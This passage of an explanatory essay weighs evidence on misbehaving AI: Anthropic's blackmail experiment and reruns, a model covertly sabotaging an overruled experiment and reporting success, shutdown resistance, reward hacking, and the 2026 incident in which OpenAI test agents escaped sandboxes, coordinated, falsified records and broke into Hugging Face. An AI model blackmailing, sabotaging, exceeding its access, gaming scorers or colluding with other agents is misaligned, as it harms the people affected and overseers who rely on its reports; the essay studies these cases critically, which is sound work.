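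The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised almost as their own child. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like the invention of a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a demand for an orange. After these findings, funding for research on ape language collapsed.

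Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

A second complaint is about missing controls. In one study, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the menacing cover story is often much of the reason a result seems threatening. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver after learning that another is better. This is formally similar to wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would call it evidence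 of a threat to humanity.

They also object to describing models in mental terms, such as saying a model "understands" that it is scheming. A model can play many characters, as an actor can, and a convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves at home.

The criticism that experiments lack proper controls applies poorly to the blackmail experiment, because Anthropic also ran versions without a threat or a conflict, and the misbehaviour almost vanished. The criticism that scenarios are contrived applies better, but Anthropic had said openly that it was searching for failures. One case is enough for that purpose, because it refutes the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail. Estimating how often a model blackmails people in normal use would require far better controls.

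The actor comparison also offers limited reassurance, because if an actor playing a gangster has access to a real company's email, the threats he sends are real. Users mostly meet one character, the helpful assistant, so how that character behaves under pressure matters, whatever lies behind it. Mental terms are a convenient way to describe and predict that behavior, as long as nobody takes them as proof of an inner life.

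Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison fails in one respect, because the apes were not rapidly getting better at language during the studies. Waiting for every possible control could delay a warning until it is too late. They still rightly reject the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, but governments and companies can take precautions before the evidence is conclusive.

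### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as drivers do when they see a police car, or worse, because it takes the situation for a game or a story in which nobody can get hurt. Researchers cannot tell from the test score alone which has happened.

The blackmail experiment offers some evidence that models behave better when they say they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use, and ran this version 500 times. The model blackmailed Johnson in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test (64.8% of all runs), compared with 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real (21.4% of all runs). In the remaining runs it did not clearly say which it was. This suggests that artificial tests could understate the problem.

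However, nobody assigned those opinions at random. A run in which the model was already leaning towards blackmail may also have been one in which it talked itself into believing that the stakes were real. Its overall behaviour changed too. The two groups together contribute

$$0.214\times 0.551+0.648\times 0.065\approx 0.16$$

so the overall blackmail rate was about 16%, or at most 30% if the model blackmailed Johnson in every run where it stayed uncommitted. Without the question, the rate had been 86% or more. Just prompting the model to wonder whether the situation was real seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

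In the shutdown test, Gemini may have behaved worse because it thought it was solving a puzzle. A commenter told Rajamanoharan and Nanda that the original instructions were not very ambiguous, because a pupil who has agreed to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz does not hide the pen. The researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. The maths was trivially easy and the shutdown warning was dramatic, so Gemini often supposed that the real puzzle was to get round the warning. It raised this possibility in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures that came after an explicit instruction to comply. If Gemini resisted because of that guess, the test overstated how much it would resist a real shutdown.

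A model's writing also doesn't always show whether it has recognized a test. Models can usually tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that this means judging someone else's conversation. A model may not apply that ability to its own situation, or it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Results from 2026

Some newer models rarely fail the original tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that, after changes to its safety training, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. *From 8B to frontier*, an independent rerun with 22 models from nine developers, found rates of 0% or 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three similar models. Telling these five models that no human would review their actions made no difference.

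The improvement did not extend to every company's models. In the same rerun, Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. An explicit safety instruction reduced DeepSeek's rate only to 64%. A good result on one test did not guarantee one on another. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

The near-zero scores are good news but hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the situation as a test in all 100 of its replies, and newer models may have read about the famous scenario in training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which reused the blackmail and leaking scenarios to try out a method of ethical reasoning, met mostly refusals and concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Training can also lower the score without correcting the model's behaviour more broadly. *Teaching Claude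 Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after practising on similar dilemmas, but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. The records show that it objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and that the project leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective in 11 of 20 runs. In the run described most fully, it reported success and admitted what it had done only after the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed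 the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

Covert sabotage is closer than blackmail to the behaviour that worries researchers, because a saboteur who goes unnoticed is harder to stop than one who sends threats. But the scenario supplied the agent's grievance, much as Summit Bridge's emails supplied the affair. Lynch and colleagues also searched especially for failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and 20 runs is a small sample, so a result of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight, so it is unclear from these runs whether its suspicion mattered.

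The newest models still differ in whether they will harm people. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested five models by having them control a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued its delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Some people would defend shooting the attacker. Shooting the protester is a much clearer case of a machine harming someone merely for being in its way, as in Hawking's anthill comparison, though it happened only in a simulation.

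### From one scenario to ordinary use

Laboratory tests can establish that a behaviour is possible. The blackmail experiment did this for models that had been through their developers' normal safety training, and it also disproved the idea that a machine needs an evolved survival instinct to act against a shutdown. How often a behaviour would occur in use is a separate matter. If s stands for a situation that an agent might meet, the overall rate of harm is

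$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{harm}\mid s)$$

Tests estimate the second factor for a few situations, which researchers usually chose because they expected trouble. They provide almost no information about P(s), how often each situation arises. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Businesses' real prompts almost never contain such language. But the article also says that models protected other models from shutdown in experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, and Song, who led the team, said those prompts did not stress goals either.

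Rare situations can still matter when agents do an enormous number of tasks. If one task in a million resembled Summit Bridge and models misbehaved in half of those, a billion tasks would produce 500 cases of misbehavior. Finding no misbehavior in a test does not rule this out, because after n independent runs without any, a model's true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000.

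Showing that a model has a lasting aim is harder still, because each run is a short episode that starts afresh. In the comments on the DeepMind rerun, a critic argued that a model does not need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out in each conversation that shutdown would get in the way of its task, and that better models will do this more often. One of the post's defenders replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous, because people can write the prompt so that accepting shutdown comes first.

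In one of DeepMind's control conditions, the shutdown request came after the maths was finished, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. A system that wanted above all to survive would have had just as much reason to resist then, so the result suggests that these 2025 models, at least, resisted shutdown to finish their task rather than to survive. But an agent whose job is to keep a company profitable would always have work left to finish, so it could still have a reason to resist.

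## Whether AI models imitate stories about rebellious machines

A model might also resist shutdown because AI systems in stories tend to. In pretraining, a model learns to continue a text the way similar texts continue, and plenty of texts, from *2001* to forum posts about Skynet, describe machines that turn on people. Suppose a researcher then gives the model a scene in which an executive is about to wipe an AI that has just read about his affair. The model may continue with blackmail because that is the most likely next event in such a story, without having any wish to survive.

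According to the imitation hypothesis, the further training that makes a model a helpful assistant works well only in situations similar to those in that training, and in unfamiliar ones the model reverts to acting like the AI described in its earlier training text. Some researchers call the result "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term from Alex Turner, lead author of the theorem about keeping options open. Others call the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it "hyperstition".

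The hypothesis that AI models imitate these stories would explain why Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive even when its replacement had the same priorities, since a machine in a film would still resist being replaced. It fits less well with Google DeepMind's shutdown test. Once its instructions were clear, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with a shutdown that would supposedly wipe it.

It is also unclear whether a model that imitates a story thinks its situation is fictional. Anthropic found that Claude blackmailed more often in runs where it said the situation was real, which is evidence against the idea that it was knowingly acting out a fiction. But characters in stories also treat their situation as real, so a model imitating one could say the same thing.

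Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic published early evidence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Their method estimates how much each training passage contributed to a particular reply. They asked a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the most influential passages came from a sequel to *2001*, in which HAL says that it enjoys working with human beings while a crew member keeps his hand near the cutoff switch. The passage closely resembles the model's reply, but its influence is an estimate, and the researchers did not retrain the model without it to see whether the model would still refuse.

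### Pretraining on different text about AI

A better test is to train several models on text that differs only in what it says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text after a filter removed about 9% of it, including most text about AI and, with it, passages about menacing machines such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents that other AI models had written for the experiment, including mock research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots. These documents made up about 1% of the total. They showed AI systems misbehaving in one model's training data and behaving well in similar situations in the other's.

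The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions each, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The extra documents covered the same scenarios as the 2,671 main questions. The researchers used another 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, to test whether any effect carried over to new scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The models in the last column had also been trained further as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

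| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Second set | Main questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models somewhat worse. It does not show that fiction is the cause, because the filter also removed news, technical papers and safety research.

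The added documents about misbehaving AI had a surprisingly weak effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the main questions and did not raise it on the second set. Random guessing would give 50%, so neither figure indicates a strong preference for misbehaviour. After further training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it early on, but they did not test this.

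The timing of the documents mattered a great deal. The rate on the main questions rose to 67% when the researchers added the documents only during the last tenth or so of pretraining, and to 74% when they added them only during the final 1%. These models were trained on only about a tenth as much of the added text, yet the increase carried over to the second set of questions. It also partly persisted after further training, when the models still made misaligned choices 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is the paper's best evidence that training on text about misbehaving AI can make a model misbehave. However, stories about HAL are scattered through ordinary training text, and developers do not normally save them for the end.

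Documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, and it carried over to the second set, but most of these documents resembled short articles about the same kind of dilemma as the test. Fiction about good AI was much less effective. In one attempt, the researchers added a kindly AI to public-domain novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. They suspect that too much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply a lesson from Huck's story to a dilemma about deceiving developers.

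Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so the researchers could afford only one of each kind, and another training run might have given somewhat different figures. The models were also far too small to work as agents, so the test measured which answer they picked, not what they would do with access to a company's email.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) covers models that people actually use. The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models:

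1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Training for other skills had produced it as a side effect.
3. Safety training had gaps, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic concluded that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test put the model in charge of an email account. When Anthropic repeated a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have gone up.

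On this account, the model treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved like an AI in such a story. The researchers tested this by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as "Claude", apparently because safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. But the model often misbehaved as Claude too, so the name explains only some of the problem. The researchers report this result only for the sabotage scenario, not for blackmail.

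They also tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would generally behave. They trained it on fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. This reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail experiment, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it.

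When Anthropic added about 12,000 stories to its other documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories seem to have helped, although fiction did little for Tice and colleagues' models. Anthropic's stories described the character's reasoning and emotions at length, and its models are much more capable, but nobody has tested which difference matters.

### What Anthropic measured and what the press reported

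Anthropic measured how behaviour changed when it changed the name or the training text, but it only inferred that science fiction originally caused the blackmail. In its technical post, it wrote that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil. To test this directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain Claude without such text and repeat the experiment, which it has not reported doing.

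Several headlines were more definite than Anthropic itself. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, a Euronews article, quotes the company's "We believe", but its headline states the claim as fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further and reports that the company had traced the behaviour to science fiction. It also wrongly describes the new training stories as showing AI characters in the same kind of predicament, when Anthropic had deliberately written about other situations. Much further down, the article calls the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete, which is about right. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) makes clear in its headline that this is the company's opinion.

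In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), the researcher Simon Lermen criticizes both the company and the coverage. He accepts that some current misbehaviour probably comes from playing roles learned in pretraining, but he sees no proof that the roles were those of evil machines. The model had also read many stories about people blackmailing people, so it could have been playing a disgruntled employee. The affair in the emails strongly hinted at a blackmail plot. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many good examples could have corrected the problem, so the success of the positive stories doesn't show what caused it.

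Anthropic's most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests, and it reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The conversations contained no evil AI and no fictional AI setting a good example.

A commenter replied to Lermen that the cause of a problem and its best cure are separate questions. They also argued that if positive stories can change a model's behaviour and the change survives further training, then expectations from pretraining must matter. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's third explanation, but it supports the claim that the behaviour came from pretraining much better than the claim that it came from science fiction. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, and its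 results suggest that text about AI is part of the cause.

### Whether imitation is less dangerous

If models are only imitating stories, that is somewhat reassuring. Amanda Gefter takes the sceptical side in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which is introduced with the remark that such tales "say more about us than they do about language models". A model that copies a character may not have any aim beyond the scene, and developers can change its behaviour with different text, as Anthropic did. Fiction is also a poor guide to taking over the world. Blackmail, for example, requires the blackmailer to reveal himself to his victim, which a machine with a serious plan would probably avoid.

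But the victim is no better off if the model was only playing a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues warn in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a system playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. Someone who has sent it money has still lost that money. The Next Web makes the same point about the blackmailed executive. An agent with the right tools might also really break into a server, which a novelist would only describe. The imitation explanation is therefore reassuring only where developers have trained the behaviour away, and the 2026 rerun of the blackmail test showed that this had not happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

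Lermen thinks that whether models imitate stories doesn't matter for much more capable systems, because a superintelligence could work out for itself that power is useful, just as a good programmer doesn't need a story about cheating to notice that editing the tests would make a program pass them. He also doubts that training a model to play a good character will keep it safe, since models learn in pretraining to switch between millions of characters and users can already talk them out of their usual one. Anthropic does not expect its methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. If imitation fully explained the blackmail, the experiment would be weak evidence for the instrumental argument, but that would not weaken the argument itself.

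The hypothesis could also pressure people to stop writing about dangerous AI. Lermen finds it suspiciously convenient for AI companies, because it shifts the blame to novelists and critics, most of whom had no idea their work would become training data. He argues that a company would be responsible if it knew such stories made its models dangerous and trained on them anyway. Tice and colleagues' results do not support ending such writing either, since adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Many of their good examples even describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Lermen would leave Skynet out of the training text but keep serious arguments about why machines might seek power, partly because a model with internet access would find them anyway.

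## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a real company that runs a widely used online library of AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The blackmail experiment, by contrast, harmed nobody, because the executive the model threatened was fictional.

Two detailed accounts of the incident came out in August. OpenAI published one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI set the dates they could examine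 and could remove confidential details. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

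The trouble had begun two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in training left a note in a storage system that the sandboxes shared, asking other agents for a missing file. By late May agents were also reaching the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both activities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on call decided that the tests could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the storage system and brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. The managers who dealt with the outage did not understand what the agents were using the system for.

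On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt system. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and by July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on the open internet. The next day, agents got their own code running on the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their tasks to join in, bringing the total who took part to about 700.

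The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Tampering could have harmed anyone who downloaded them.

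The attack ended partly by luck. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, though nobody at OpenAI yet knew of the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

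### Why the agents did it

The agents already had the test answers that early news reports said they were trying to steal in the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the tasks were probably impossible to solve by the permitted route. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task.

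The agents kept going because some had read the research paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. To make their cheating pass, some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, while others tried to interfere with the scorer or falsify the record. They looked to Hugging Face because it might hold material from earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked.

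Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most attackers gave more than one reason. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
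| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only whether the code was correct, so an agent could have passed days earlier by submitting the code it already had, and the break-in could not have improved its score.

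### Reward hacking and three other causes

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the incident, beginning with reward hacking. Like the boat that went in circles, the agents pursued the score instead of what the developers wanted, but they also reasoned about how the scoring might work and planned accordingly.

The agents seem to have learned this behavior in training. OpenAI found that one agent, tasked with recreating a piece of software, broke into its testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. It had briefly considered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Training reinforced attempts to probe the test system, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which Yoshua Bengio explains that a scoring program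 that fails to detect cheating still rewards it, making the model more likely to cheat again.

The second pattern was that the agents rarely gave up, even after concluding that a task was impossible. The ones that drove the incident had enormous budgets for reasoning. OpenAI had given the agents no good way to stop, and its new training rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken.

The third was unauthorized communication. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where they should have worked alone. The maze agent similarly kept heading for the corner after the cheese had moved.

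Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. An agent cannot authorize another agent to attack a company, but the first agent did not check who had sent the message or whether the sender had the authority to give permission.

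### How far it resembled an uprising

The agents coordinated in ways that would fit in a film. One agent with a large budget split the work among hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action and began signing messages cryptographically to guard against impostors. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", although programmers also use "swarm" for ordinary groups of cooperating programs.

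They also knew they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, and nearly all of those agents continued. One reasoned that it should go on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least a fifth of the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying the record, and about 7% contained faked results. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to.

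The incidents differed from an uprising mainly in the agents' goal, which was to pass a test. In fiction, Skynet acts to survive and Colossus to make humans obey. The agents falsified records to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people. The faked results they found were small trials, though better fakes would have been harder to spot. Some agents also ended their own runs to help others, which does not suggest a drive for self-preservation.

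However, the agents took serious actions in pursuit of a trivial aim. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful later, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. The agents targeted Hugging Face only because it might hold clues about a scorer.

The swarm was also often confused. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One accidentally impersonated another. Another proposed a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent. Some agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. Some limits held, but the agent that vetoed the email had also found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

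OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This finding is more reassuring for ChatGPT users than it is about the risk of a takeover, because companies run their most capable models internally first, and this incident happened during internal testing.

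People stopped the attack, and the agents put up little resistance at the end. As Hugging Face withdrew their access, one agent thought the server was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another told the board that its credentials no longer worked. But people had missed the warnings for weeks. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

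The incident therefore bears most on one of the three conditions for a takeover, the failure of human oversight. It also shows that agents will take access they know to be unauthorized without anyone suggesting it. It is much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting control, because their purpose ended with the test.

### A warning shot or an overblown story

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It argues that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agrees in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and adds that the incident might be the last such warning.

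Security specialists were more sceptical. In *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that "the rogue AI narrative is definitely overblown", because the agents relied on lapses that human attackers exploit every day. He was still impressed by their speed, and called it a serious wake-up call that they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement".

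Hutchins has a point about incentives, since a company that sells AI may gain from a story about how capable its AI is. But the main facts do not depend only on OpenAI's account, because Hugging Face published its own findings and outsiders read the transcripts. Bernstein is right that much of the attack was ordinary, though the agents also found several previously unknown flaws. His objection is about how the agents broke in, while OpenAI's warning is mostly that no person chose the target, which is no less worrying when the methods are familiar. He is right that the agents were not "rogue AI" if the term means a machine with its own plans for humanity.

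### OpenAI's other cases

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misaligned behaviour on a page it set up after the Hugging Face attack. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. Unreliable graders are a particular problem because developers depend on them to catch reward hacking.

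One case sounds more like a revolt than the Hugging Face attack does. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased model that, during training, left notes for its own future work telling itself to answer to no company or government and to "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but a cause for concern. The wording resembles the instructions people write to get chatbots to ignore their rules, so the model may have been imitating those, though even imitated instructions could change what it did next.

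The Australian case caused the most political trouble. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime minister Anthony Albanese said in September that no personal information was believed to be involved at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The breach may also have affected three other government systems, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

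Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Altman said in October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

### A low rate and a rare disaster

More than a billion people use OpenAI's products every week and there are only 19 published cases, so an ordinary user is very unlikely to meet a rogue agent. But most of these cases arose in training or testing, where there was no user. Calculating how often agents go rogue would require the total number of agent runs, which OpenAI has not published.

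The count is also too low. OpenAI decides which cases to disclose, and in September outside researchers found that its agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list covering several companies, warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies have missed or not reported.

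Even a perfect count would not settle the risk, because a total loss depends on how bad each event is as well as how often it happens. If event i has a yearly probability p and causes harm h, then

$$\text{expected yearly harm}=\sum_i p_i\,h_i$$

If a thousand small incidents a year cost $10,000 each, they cost $10 million in total. A $1 trillion disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected annual cost of $100 million, ten times as much, but would most likely not appear in a decade of records. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real probability of a disaster, and it cannot be estimated from a record of small incidents.

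Averages can also mislead when agents influence one another. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day and act independently, about 100 misbehave each day, and the number almost never passes 150. If instead something causes all of them to misbehave on one day in a hundred, and none misbehaves on the other days, the average is still 1%, but on that one day people have to deal with 10,000 misbehaving agents at once. The Hugging Face attack was closer to this second pattern. On July 11, the share of agents on the message board that were taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them found a way in.

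The low rate is some reason to trust today's models with their usual safeguards. Agents carry out an enormous number of tasks, so if they readily turned to serious harm whenever they had the chance, far worse cases should have occurred by now. The rate is weaker evidence about more capable models, or about tests that a company runs with the safeguards reduced.

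## What experts estimate and how far their estimates count

The probability of a takeover cannot be calculated from records of small incidents, so estimates rely on people's judgement. Recent estimates range from about 2% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the newest large set of estimates. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate predictions on short-term questions). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 5% and 10% if AI by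 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

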